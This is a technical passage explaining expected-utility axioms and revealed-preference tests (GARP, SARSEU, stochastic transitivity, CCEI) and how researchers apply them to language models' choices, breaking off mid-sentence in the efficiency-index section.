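# Measuring departures from expected-utility maximisation in AI agents

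## What expected-utility maximisation asks of an agent

Expected-utility maximisation is a rule for choosing between options whose results are uncertain. An agent that follows it behaves as though it gave each possible result a number for how desirable it found that result, weighted each number by the result's probability, and took the option with the highest total. Economists and philosophers have long used the rule as a theory of how people ought to choose and, with less success, as a description of how they do. Researchers now judge AI systems by it too, because people have begun to let language models negotiate for them, summarise loan applications and advise on savings. No person or AI system follows the rule without exception.

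### Options, lotteries and utilities

An outcome is a way things could turn out for the agent. An option is anything the agent could choose, and the options on offer in one decision form a menu. Decision theorists call an option a lottery when it leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. An agent prefers one option to another when it finds the first more worth choosing. A utility function $u$ assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery $L$ that yields outcome $O_k$ with probability $p_k$ is

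$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k).$$

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, we can find Bangkok's utility by offering the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, then raising the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at three quarters, the lottery's expected utility is $\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \cdot 1 = \tfrac34$, so Bangkok's utility is also ¾. This number also determines what the traveller should choose in situations they have not yet faced. A 60% chance of Cardiff with a 40% chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.6, so the traveller should choose Bangkok instead. A coin flip between Bangkok and Cardiff has an expected utility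 of 0.875, so the traveller should choose it over Bangkok for certain.

The values 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If we had assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok would have come out at 4, and every choice would have stayed the same. In general, if $u$ fits an agent's preferences, then so does $a\,u + b$, for any positive $a$ and any $b$. An agent's choices therefore determine its utilities only up to the choice of zero and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

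The choice of scale matters when measuring mistakes. A traveller who chooses the 60% lottery over Bangkok loses 0.15 of utility on the first scale and 0.6 on the second, so "the agent lost 0.15 of utility" is meaningless unless the scale is specified. Comparing two agents is harder still, because one may dread Amsterdam while the other finds it slightly dull, even if both have exactly the preferences described above. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) addresses this by assigning 0 to the worst consequence in a study and 1 to the best. Without such a convention, doubling all the utilities has the same effect on Helzner's choice model as doubling the number that describes how sharply the agent responds to them.

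### The four axioms

Nobody can observe a utility function directly, but John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that this is not necessary. They proved that some utility function fits an agent's preferences over lotteries if and only if those preferences satisfy four conditions, called axioms. The theorem concerns preferences over every possible lottery, but a tester sees only a finite number of choices and so needs different theorems. It also does not specify what happens inside the agent, which need not calculate anything.

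The notation $L \succeq M$ means that the agent finds $L$ at least as good as $M$, $L \succ M$ that it strictly prefers $L$, and $L \sim M$ that it is indifferent. The mixture $pL + (1-p)N$ is a lottery that yields $L$ with probability $p$ and $N$ otherwise. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) turns each axiom into prompts for language models, and these prompts are a useful check on what the axioms mean in practice.

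Completeness holds that the agent can rank any two lotteries, ties included:

$$L \succeq M \quad \text{or} \quad M \succeq L.$$

A model violates completeness if, asked to choose between 100 dollars today and 105 dollars tomorrow, it answers that the two cannot be compared. Tak and colleagues also count it as a violation when a model changes its answer after the two options swap places. That stretches the axiom, since a model that always picks the first option still gives an answer every time, even though its choice doesn't depend on the money. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, completeness holds automatically if preference is defined as what an agent chooses and the agent has to choose, so a prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" leaves little of the axiom to test.

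Transitivity rules out circles:

$$\text{if } L \succeq M \text{ and } M \succeq N, \text{ then } L \succeq N.$$

One of the test sets uses three acts: telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that results in a death, and staying silent when that results in a death. A model that ranks the lie above the truth, the truth above silence, and silence above the lie violates the transitivity axiom. No utility function can represent this ranking, because the lie would need a higher utility than itself.

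Continuity says that a good enough chance of something better makes up for a small enough chance of something worse:

$$\text{if } L \succ M \succ N, \text{ then } M \sim pL + (1-p)N \text{ for some } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A coding agent violates continuity if it prefers finishing a job quickly to finishing it slowly, but refuses the quick method whenever there is any chance of deleting the user's files. This violation is hard to detect, because an agent that refuses at odds of one in a million might still accept at one in a billion. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options. Tak and colleagues offer a model 20 dollars for certain or a lottery between 30 dollars and 10. They raise the chance of the 30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five points and expect the model to switch once from the sure payment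 to the lottery. A model that switches back and forth departs from expected utility, but it violates independence rather than continuity, because independence implies that a higher chance of the better prize is always an improvement.

Independence says that whatever two lotteries have in common should make no difference to the choice between them:

$$L \succeq M \quad \text{exactly when} \quad pL + (1-p)N \succeq pM + (1-p)N,$$

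for every $N$ and every $p$ above 0. The best-known violation comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who described it in 1953. Picture a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in dollars.

| Menu | Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| First | B | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
| Second | C | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
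| Second | D | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

Many people take A from the first menu and D from the second. In one experiment from 1974, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites, 17 of 29 subjects did. Yet within each menu the last column is the same for both options, and with that column covered up the two menus are identical. The algebra is short. Set the utility of winning nothing to 0, which the free choice of zero allows. Choosing A over B then means

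$$u(1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(5\text{m}) + 0.89\,u(1\text{m}), \quad \text{that is,} \quad 0.11\,u(1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(5\text{m}),$$

while choosing D over C means $0.10\,u(5\text{m}) > 0.11\,u(1\text{m})$. No utility function satisfies both.

A language model that was given the two menus in separate conversations could easily make the same pair of choices. The choices violate the axioms only when taken together, and even then they do not quite settle which axiom has failed. Helzner recalls that the philosopher Isaac Levi explained the Allais choices by keeping independence and giving up the assumption that an agent can compare any two options. Not everyone accepts that a rational agent must obey all four axioms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the theory.

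### When the probabilities are the agent's own

Lotteries come with their probabilities attached. Most decisions don't, and an agent deciding whether to install a software update has to judge for itself how likely the update is to break something. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases in 1954. In Savage's version an option, or act, assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and the agent ranks acts by their subjective expected utility (SEU),

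$$U(f) = \sum_s P(s)\, u(f(s)),$$

where $f(s)$ is the outcome of act $f$ in state $s$ and $P$ is the agent's own probability function.

An expected-utility maximiser deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk might assign a utility of 1 to staying dry without the umbrella, 0 to getting soaked, and 0.8 to carrying the umbrella in any weather. If it puts the chance of rain at 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 and carrying it has 0.8, so the agent takes the umbrella. If it puts the chance at 10%, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella at home rises to 0.9, so the agent leaves it.

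Savage's axioms begin with completeness and transitivity. The sure-thing principle takes the place of independence and requires an agent comparing two acts to ignore the states in which they lead to the same outcome. Another axiom, which ties choices to beliefs, requires that the size of the prize not affect which of two events an agent would rather bet on. Suppose an AI agent managing two servers would rather bet on server X failing this week than on server Y failing when the prize is 10 dollars, but would rather bet on Y when the prize is 1,000 dollars. No single set of probabilities accounts for both preferences. Savage proved that when all of the axioms hold, the agent's preferences determine a single probability function and a utility function that is fixed, as before, up to its zero and unit.

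Savage's theorem recovers an agent's beliefs from its preferences alone, but it requires preferences over an enormous range of acts, including some that nobody could perform, such as a walk that ends in a soaking whether or not it rains. A few real choices are not enough to identify those beliefs. The agent that carries an umbrella may think rain 30% likely, or it may think rain 10% likely and hardly mind the umbrella, with a utility of 0.95 for carrying it.

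### Consistency, correctness and luck

These axioms don't specify what an agent should want. Andrews stresses that a model can satisfy all of them with a terrible utility function and terrible beliefs. Helzner distinguishes three ways to assess an agent's choices: checking them against each other, checking them against a key of right answers, and looking at how things turned out. The Allais menus show how much the results of these assessments can differ.

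Suppose the grader's answer key is based on expected dollars. B is worth $1.39 million on average against $1 million for A, and D is worth $500,000 against $110,000 for C, so the key is B and D. An agent that picks A and C gets both wrong, but its choices are consistent, because they maximise expected utility for anyone who cares much more about the first million than about the next four. An agent that picks A and D is inconsistent but scores higher, with one out of two. Picking B, as the key requires, isn't a bad decision even though the agent gets nothing if ticket 1 comes up.

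There is often no answer key for judging an agent's choices. Helzner had language models sort insurance claims and could not credibly construct a key, because that would have meant paying experts to decide every case, and experts disagree. Consistency can be checked without a key, which is a large part of its appeal for testing AI. But a consistency test can easily become a test of correct answers. Tak and colleagues tell the model in their continuity and independence prompts to maximise its monetary gain. With that instruction, each question has a right answer, and a model that calculates correctly will pass. A good score is then at least as much evidence that the model can follow instructions and do arithmetic as that it has stable preferences of its own.

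### What counts as a choice by a language model

All of the theory above takes for granted that the agent chose something. With a language model, what the tester has is a reply to a prompt, and often the reply is partly random. In the simplest set-up the model must answer with a single token, a unit of text such as "A" or "B". The model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and the software draws one token with probability

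$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the sampling temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually change. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this is exactly the formula economists use for a chooser whose utilities are subject to random shocks. Suppose "A" scores one point more than "B" and other tokens are negligible. The model then answers "A" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. Its ranking never changes, but a tester who asks once may well record the wrong one.

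The effect compounds over several questions. Suppose a model favours X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z, each with probability 73%. These tendencies are transitive, but if each question is asked once, the three replies will form a cycle about one time in five. Buchanan and Foster therefore define the preferred option as the one with the higher probability. They either read the scores directly or, where a company hides them, estimate the probabilities from repeated replies.

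Repeating a question does not reveal a model's preference if the model is responding to the order of the options rather than their content. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the six-month option could meet. The model picked the ten-year option about half the time. It was mostly choosing by the options' position on the page, and the size of the reward made practically no difference, though its answers could be mistaken for indifference or confusion. With no deadline in the prompt, the same model kept a stable preference when the options changed places. Tak and colleagues found a similar problem in another small model, which seemed neutral between a gamble with known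 odds and one with unknown odds but was following the order of presentation.

Studies differ on how widespread this is. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas (six levels of severity, each in two presentation orders), and no model's choices were transitive in all 12. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models about flights, restaurants and consumer products, and found that the spread of answers changed little with temperature, wording or order. The choice of model mattered more than the phrasing of the question. For the investment choices they studied, Buchanan and Foster's results fall between these two. Moving an option or adding an obviously inferior third one changed how strongly a model favoured its choice, but seldom which option it favoured, so the instability appeared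 mainly when two options were nearly tied.

One model may also not amount to one agent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's contradictory replies come from several different rankings, any of which may determine a given reply. The moral-dilemma study looked for such a mixture and found little evidence of it; where choices were transitive, a single ranking usually explained them. The tasks differed, so both could be right. A tester still has to decide what to treat as the agent. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, such as weather forecaster, and checking consistency only within the batch, since it isn't clear that a model should be consistent across different characters. The description of the agent should also say whether the model reasons before it answers, because Tak and colleagues found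 that models that did so complied more with the axioms.

Some of an agent's choices will conflict even when the tester fixes its role, balances the order of options and repeats every question many times. One agent might contradict itself once in a thousand questions, between options it barely distinguishes, while another answers at random. On a strict reading of the axioms, both fail. Andrews sees value in an exact test because once a model passes a complete one, nobody can object that those choices are inconsistent. Helzner objects that a verdict of "rational" or "not" omits how closely and reliably an agent keeps to the standard, which is what an evaluator most wants to know. This leaves open whether a tester should record a verdict or a measure, and what unit a measure should use.

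## Pass-or-fail tests on a finite set of choices

Pass-or-fail tests on a finite set of choices come from revealed preference, a field started by economists who could infer shoppers' preferences only from what they bought. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces this work from Paul Samuelson, who proposed the first condition on such purchases in 1938, to Hal Varian, who set out practical tests in 1982. The field's main results are representation theorems, under which a list of choices satisfies certain axioms if and only if we can rationalise it, which means finding a utility function, and probabilities where none are given, that make every choice optimal.

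### Purchases and GARP

Suppose an AI shopping agent has 12 dollars a day to spend on tea and coffee for an office. On Monday a packet of tea costs 3 dollars and a packet of coffee costs 4. On Tuesday tea costs 4 dollars and coffee costs 3. The agent buys three packets of coffee on Monday and three packets of tea on Tuesday, spending all 12 dollars each day.

On Monday the agent chose the coffee, although the three packets of tea would have cost 9 dollars, which was 3 dollars under its budget. On Tuesday it chose the tea, although the coffee would have been 3 dollars under its budget. If more is always better, Monday's choice implies that the coffee has higher utility than the tea, and Tuesday's implies the reverse, so no utility function rationalises both choices.

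To state the general rule, let $x^t$ be the bundle of goods the agent bought on occasion $t$, $p^t$ the list of prices at the time, and $p^t \cdot x$ the cost of a bundle $x$ at those prices. If

$$p^t \cdot x^s \le p^t \cdot x^t,$$

the agent could have afforded $x^s$ when it bought $x^t$, and economists say that $x^t$ is directly revealed preferred to $x^s$. These comparisons can form chains: if $x^1$ is directly revealed preferred to $x^2$, and $x^2$ to $x^3$, then $x^1$ is revealed preferred to $x^3$ even if the agent never had the chance to choose between them. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that

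$$\text{if } x^t \text{ is revealed preferred to } x^s, \text{ then } p^s \cdot x^t \ge p^s \cdot x^s.$$

A bundle that ranks at least as high as $x^s$ must not have been cheaper than $x^s$ when the agent bought $x^s$. The test has to check chains of comparisons because, with three or more goods, purchases can form a cycle even when no two of them conflict directly.

Giving an agent a budget to spend is an efficient way to learn its preferences. A choice between two lotteries shows how the agent ranks that pair, but a purchase shows how it ranks one bundle against every other bundle it could have afforded. Andrews suggests asking a language model to divide retirement savings among funds, or working hours among tasks.

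### Afriat's theorem

Any agent that maximises a utility function and always wants more of something satisfies GARP. Conversely, the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function rationalises all of them. His proof also gives a method for building one.

First, find two numbers for each purchase, a utility level $U_t$ and a positive rate $\lambda_t$, such that for every pair of purchases

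$$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t \, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t).$$

We can read $\lambda_t$ as the utility of one more dollar on occasion $t$. The inequality then limits how much better $x^s$ can be than the bundle the agent actually bought: by no more than the extra dollars it would have cost, valued at $\lambda_t$ each. Such numbers exist exactly when the purchases satisfy GARP, and a computer can find them quickly because the inequalities are linear. Then define

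$$U(x) = \min_t \left[\, U_t + \lambda_t \, p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \,\right].$$

Any bundle the agent could have afforded on occasion $t$ cost no more than $x^t$, so the term for $t$ is at most $U_t$, and so is the minimum. The bundle $x^t$ itself reaches $U_t$, so every purchase was the best the agent could afford.

The function built this way is concave, which roughly means that extra units add less and less utility. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, points out that if purchases of this kind fit any utility function for an agent that always wants more of something, they also fit a concave one. Assuming concavity therefore makes the test no stricter. Many other functions will usually fit the same purchases, so passing GARP doesn't identify a unique utility function.

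### From some utility function to expected utility

GARP concerns utility maximisation in general, and expected utility is a special case. To test for expected utility, economists reinterpret the goods. One good might be a dollar that the agent receives only if it rains tomorrow, and the other a dollar it receives only if tomorrow is dry. A bundle is then a bet with a payoff for each state. Suppose an agent buys two such bundles with tokens.

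| Purchase | Price of a rain dollar | Price of a dry dollar | Payoff if it rains | Payoff if it is dry | Tokens spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 20 | 30 | 80 |

These choices satisfy GARP. At the second set of prices, the agent chose (20, 30) when (3, 2) would have cost 7 of its 80 tokens, so (20, 30) is revealed preferred to (3, 2). At the first set of prices, (20, 30) would have cost 70 tokens and the agent had 8, so choosing (3, 2) does not reveal the opposite preference, and there is no cycle.

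By Afriat's theorem, some utility function fits the agent's choices. One such function assigns 2 units to each dollar on a dry day. On a rainy day, it assigns 4 units to each of the first three dollars, which the agent might need for the bus, and 1 unit to each further dollar. With 8 tokens at the first prices, the agent can reach at most 16 units, which (3, 2) provides. With 80 tokens at the second prices, it can reach at most 89, which (20, 30) provides.

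Under SEU, however, a dollar has the same utility function $u$ in every state, and only the probabilities differ. Write $\mu_1$ for the agent's probability of rain and $\mu_2$ for its probability of a dry day, since $p$ now stands for prices. Write $u'(x)$ for the utility of one more dollar on top of $x$. At the best affordable bundle, the last token spent on each state brings the same gain in expected utility, which gives

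$$\mu_s \, u'(x_s) = \lambda \, p_s \quad \text{for each state } s.$$

For the first purchase, this condition gives $\mu_1 u'(3) = 2 \mu_2 u'(2)$. If $u$ is concave, $u'(3)$ is no larger than $u'(2)$, so rain must be at least twice as likely as a dry day. For the second purchase, the condition gives $2\mu_1 u'(20) = \mu_2 u'(30)$, and $u'(30)$ is no larger than $u'(20)$, so rain must be at most half as likely as a dry day. Each purchase makes sense alone, since an agent may buy more of the more expensive payoff if it thinks that state is more likely, but no single pair of probabilities accounts for both purchases.

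Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, turned this reasoning into a test that never mentions the unknown probabilities. Multiplying the two conditions together makes $\mu$ and $\lambda$ cancel:

$$\frac{u'(3)}{u'(2)} \cdot \frac{u'(30)}{u'(20)} = \frac{2}{1} \cdot \frac{2}{1} = 4.$$

If $u$ is concave, neither fraction on the left can exceed 1, so the product of prices on the right should be at most 1, but it is 4.

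For any number of states and purchases, the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility (SARSEU) works as follows. List pairs of payoffs from the data, with the larger payoff of each pair on the left. Choose the pairs so that each state appears on the left as often as on the right, and so does each purchase. These two conditions make the unknown terms cancel. For every such list of $n$ pairs, the prices must satisfy

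$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{price of the payoff on the left of pair } i}{\text{price of the payoff on the right of pair } i} \le 1.$$

In the example the pairs are (3, 2) and (30, 20). Echenique and Saito proved that a list of purchases satisfies SARSEU if and only if some positive probabilities and some increasing, concave utility function rationalise it as SEU maximisation. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so linear programming can test for SARSEU efficiently, without a manual search through the lists of pairs.

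Unlike GARP, SARSEU assumes that $u$ is concave, so an agent that enjoys gambling could maximise expected utility and still fail. A taste for gambling can't explain the failure in the example, though. At the first prices, the agent spent 8 tokens when it could have swapped its payoffs, taking 2 if it rains and 3 if it is dry, for 7. It paid more to have the larger payoff on the rainy day, so it must think rain likelier, whatever the shape of $u$. At the second prices, the swap would have cost 70 tokens rather than 80, so the agent must think a dry day likelier. Larry Epstein published this swapping test in 2000, and it makes no assumption about attitudes to risk. Echenique describes a more general method, due to Polisson and colleagues, that tests expected utility without assuming concavity. It is easy to compute when the probabilities are known, but when they are the agent's own beliefs,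 no efficient algorithm is known for solving the corresponding inequalities.

An agent can also fail SARSEU while holding one stable set of probabilities. In an example from Echenique and Saito, an agent buys payoffs of 2 in both states when a dollar in state 2 costs twice as much as a dollar in state 1. When the two cost the same, it buys a payoff of 8 in state 1 and nothing in state 2. The price product is 2, so the agent fails, but its choices fit an agent that always treats the states as equally likely and ranks bets by something other than expected utility. Test designers can choose budgets that distinguish this failure from a failure to hold one set of probabilities. But Echenique and Saito show that with only two states and two purchases, SEU can't be distinguished from a rival theory in which a cautious agent judges each bet by the worst of several probability estimates.

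Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran these tests on human subjects in a similar market. Most subjects' choices, like those of the agent with the bus fare, fitted some utility function but not SEU. It is not known whether the same is true of language models. Andrews looked for revealed-preference tests of SEU on their choices and, as of August 2026, had found none.

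### For and against a verdict

Andrews makes the strongest case for exact tests. Most benchmarks check only some of the axioms, so a model that passes may fail a different check. A test based on an if-and-only-if theorem avoids this problem. If a model's purchases satisfy SARSEU, some probabilities and some concave utility function account for all of them, so no further analysis of the same purchases can show a conflict with SEU. As with any consistency check, the tester needs no answer key, and software can generate far more budgets than a human subject would complete.

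Another advantage of a pass-or-fail verdict is that it does not depend on an index. Economists have several indices for grading how badly choices violate GARP or SARSEU, and Andrews finds a drawback in each of the main ones. For example, the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) can give a perfect score to purchases that violate GARP. Two testers who prefer different indices may rank the same models differently, but they will agree on which models satisfy the axiom. Andrews still attaches a graded penalty to each theorem, partly because a developer training a model to be more consistent needs to know whether it is improving.

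The guarantee covers only the choices collected. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a specialist persona, such as a biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. Andrews would also count it as a violation when a model's choices conflict only because the tester reworded the problem. Rawat reviews such tests on language models and finds that the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject matter. Rawat recommends treating the results as diagnostics of one trained system rather than as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

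*AI Decision Evaluation* (Helzner, 2026) illustrates its objection to pass-or-fail verdicts with software that decides which insurance claims to escalate. One system chooses inconsistently when escalating and not escalating have nearly equal expected values, but loses little by it. Another handles routine claims well but neglects unlikely, very expensive outcomes. Both fail, and the verdict is "too blunt" to show that the second system is much more dangerous. A third system could pass if it consistently makes a different trade-off from the one the insurer endorses.

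Varian made a similar complaint about economics decades earlier. In *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* (Varian, 1990), he called exact revealed-preference tests "sharp" because the data fail if they contain even one small inconsistency. Hardly anyone believes that firms or consumers optimise exactly, so we learn little from rejecting that hypothesis. Varian argued that nearly optimal behaviour is as good as optimal behaviour for most purposes, and that a statistical test doesn't help if it merely detects ever smaller departures as the data accumulate.

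The easily collected data that Andrews values make this problem worse, because adding choices to a test can create violations but never remove them. Suppose an agent makes a stray choice once in a thousand questions, and any stray choice causes a violation. The same agent will pass a test of 100 questions about 90% of the time and a test of 5,000 questions less than 1% of the time. Andrews's argument is strongest for an agent that passes, and Helzner's for one that fails. Nearly every agent will fail a long test, so the result does little to distinguish between agents.

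### Verdicts on random choices

Language models usually make some stray choices, so even a model with a clear ranking can produce a cycle when a tester asks each question only once. A fair verdict has to be based on the model's probability of giving each answer, which the tester can only estimate.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, show how this can work for transitivity. Let $P_{AB}$ be the probability that a model picks A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

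$$\text{if } P_{AB} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } P_{BC} \ge \tfrac12, \text{ then } P_{AC} \ge \tfrac12.$$

This treats the model as having one ranking that it follows imperfectly. The mixture model instead supposes that the model draws a complete ranking at random before each answer. Every ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C, which leads to the condition

$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \le 1.$$

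A model can satisfy either condition while violating the other. If it draws the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, which fits the mixture model but violates weak stochastic transitivity. If it picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time but A over C only 60% of the time, it satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but violates the mixture condition, because the sum is 1.2 and the limit is 1. A tester therefore has to decide what "transitive" means for a random chooser before judging the model.

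Song and colleagues tested ten of Meta's older open models, six versions of Llama 2 and four of Llama 3. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half were Chat or Instruct models, trained further to converse and follow instructions. The questions came from five sets of five gambles, three of them devised by the psychologist Amos Tversky in 1969 to provoke cycles in people's preferences. In one set, the gambles range in small steps from a 7/24 chance of 5.00 to an 11/24 chance of 4.00. Someone comparing neighbouring gambles may ignore the slight difference in odds and choose the bigger prize, but then notice the larger difference between the two extremes and choose the better odds.

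Each model had to answer with a single token. The researchers showed it every pair in both orders, in six formats that displayed odds and money differently, with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 answers. For each model, gamble set and format, they computed a Bayes factor for each of the two conditions. This is the probability of the observed answers if the condition holds, divided by their probability if the model could have any choice probabilities. They counted a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive, which lets a tester withhold a verdict when there is too little data.

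Of the 600 Bayes factors, 11 counted against transitivity. Ten of these concerned the mixture model and one concerned weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from Chat or Instruct models, including seven from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model. Six occurred in the format that gave odds as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize. Song and colleagues suspect that these models' additional training made their answers more variable, but the experiment can't establish the cause.

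The base models had no failures, but this could be either because they had consistent preferences or because their answers did not depend on the gambles. The researchers pooled the two presentation orders, so a model that always picked the gamble listed first would have split its answers evenly on every pair. Even splits lie well inside the region that the mixture model allows, so the test would have counted them as evidence for transitivity.

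### How easily could a random chooser pass?

Passing a test means little if almost any behaviour would pass. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, point out that when data satisfy revealed-preference conditions, this may be a success for the theory or a sign that the conditions rule out almost nothing. To investigate, economists work out how an agent with no preferences would do on the test. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces this idea to Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers choosing at random on their budget lines. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, used it to measure a test's power, which is the chance that the test detects a departure of a given kind if there is one. Bronars power is the share of random choosers who fail.

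We can calculate the test's power exactly for the two orders of tea and coffee. A violation occurs only if the agent spends more than four sevenths of its money on the more expensive drink on both days. If the agent divides its money at random, with every split equally likely, this has probability 3/7 each day and $\tfrac37 \cdot \tfrac37 = \tfrac{9}{49}$ for both. The test therefore has a power of about 18%, so a random chooser passes about 82% of the time.

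Adding more budgets makes a test much better at detecting random choice. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5, another old model, a series of budgets chosen so that 99.9% of simulated random choosers would violate GARP. Power can vary just as widely within one study. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), which examined whether people consider related decisions together or one at a time, used one test that 43% of random choosers would pass and another that only about one in ten million would. Allowing two errors on the first test raised its pass rate for random choosers to 59%.

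Adding goods makes GARP easier to pass by chance, even though it gives an agent more to weigh up. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proved that, with a fixed number of purchases and prices that keep varying across goods, the share of random choosers who violate GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. A violation requires purchases that favour goods when they are relatively expensive, as the tea and coffee orders did. Random spending over many goods seldom favours the expensive ones strongly, for the same reason that a long run of coin flips seldom comes out nearly all heads.

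The effect appears well before the numbers become large. Crawford and Tian simulated purchases at prices that varied as much as those in scanner data from households in the Denver area. With ten purchases, random choosers satisfied GARP more than 90% of the time once there were nine goods. Even with 50 purchases, the pass rate reached 95% at 20 goods. Stricter theories restored much of the power. With 24 goods and ten purchases, nearly all random choosers satisfied GARP, but only 0.5% satisfied a version that divided the goods into six groups and required total utility to be the sum of the groups' utilities. SEU also requires utility to be a sum across states, so SARSEU is at least as hard to pass as GARP on the same data and can be much harder.

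The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a correction for undemanding tests in 1991. If $r$ is the share of agents that pass and $a$ is the share of random choosers that would pass, the index of predictive success is

$$m = r - a.$$

The index runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the agents do no better than chance. If nine out of ten AI agents pass the tea and coffee test, which 82% of random choosers would pass, the index is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08. If only six out of ten pass a test that 5% of random choosers would pass, the index is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the lower pass rate is much better evidence that the agents maximise something. A single agent scores 0.18 for passing the tea and coffee test and −0.82 for failing it, because that test is hard to fail.

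Both measures depend on what "random" means. Song and colleagues report that for five options, only 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and 5% satisfy the mixture model. An agent whose choice probabilities are themselves drawn at random would therefore usually fail both tests, but an agent that flips a fair coin for every answer would pass both, because its choice probabilities are all one half.

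An agent can also choose without weighing anything up by following a fixed rule. Suppose a language model always spends half its tokens on each of two states, whatever the prices and whatever it has read about the weather. Its purchases satisfy GARP and SARSEU on every set of budgets, because an expected-utility maximiser with even odds and logarithmic utility would buy exactly the same amounts. The rule therefore passes even when the test has high Bronars power. A tester who suspects such a rule can change the forecast in the prompt and see whether the purchases change.

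## How much the choices must be altered to become consistent

An agent that fails GARP may have come very close to passing. Economists measure how close by finding the smallest change to the record of its choices that removes every violation of the axiom. Some measures change the budgets, while others discard choices or adjust the prices and beliefs behind the choices. These measures can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

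### Shrinking every budget

The most widely used measure is the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI), which Afriat introduced in the early 1970s. GARP compares each purchase with every other bundle that the agent could have afforded on its full budget. The CCEI uses only a fraction $e$ of each budget, so $x^t$ counts as directly revealed preferred to $x^s$ only if

$$p^t \cdot x^s \le e \, p^t \cdot x^t.$$

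Lowering $e$ removes comparisons and therefore violations. The CCEI is the value of $e$ below which no violation remains, and it equals 1 for purchases that satisfy GARP. A computer can find it quickly by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, with one GARP check at each step.

Here are two agents that each made two purchases, with prices in dollars.

| Agent | Prices of goods 1 and 2 | Bundle bought | Spent | Cost of the agent's other bundle |
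|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2, 1 | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 (80% of budget) |
| Agent 1 | 1, 2 | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 (80% of budget) |
| Agent 2 | 1, 1 | (10, 0) | 10 | 9.90 (99% of budget) |
| Agent 2 | 0.50, 1 | (0, 9.9) | 9.90 | 5 (51% of budget) |

Both agents violate GARP because, in each of its two choices, the agent passed over a cheaper bundle that it chose the other time. A cycle needs both comparisons, so removing either one ends the violation. Agent 1's comparisons disappear once $e$ drops below 0.80, so its CCEI is 0.80. Agent 2's first comparison disappears once $e$ drops below 0.99, so its CCEI is 0.99.

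Agent 2 is nearly perfect by this measure, even though it spent everything on good 1 when the two goods cost the same and everything on good 2 after the price of good 1 halved. Agent 1 also bought more of whichever good was more expensive, but it moved only two units each way.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain what the high score means. If an agent's CCEI is 0.99, there is some utility function under which it never spent much more than 1% too much for the utility it got. For Agent 2, one such function is

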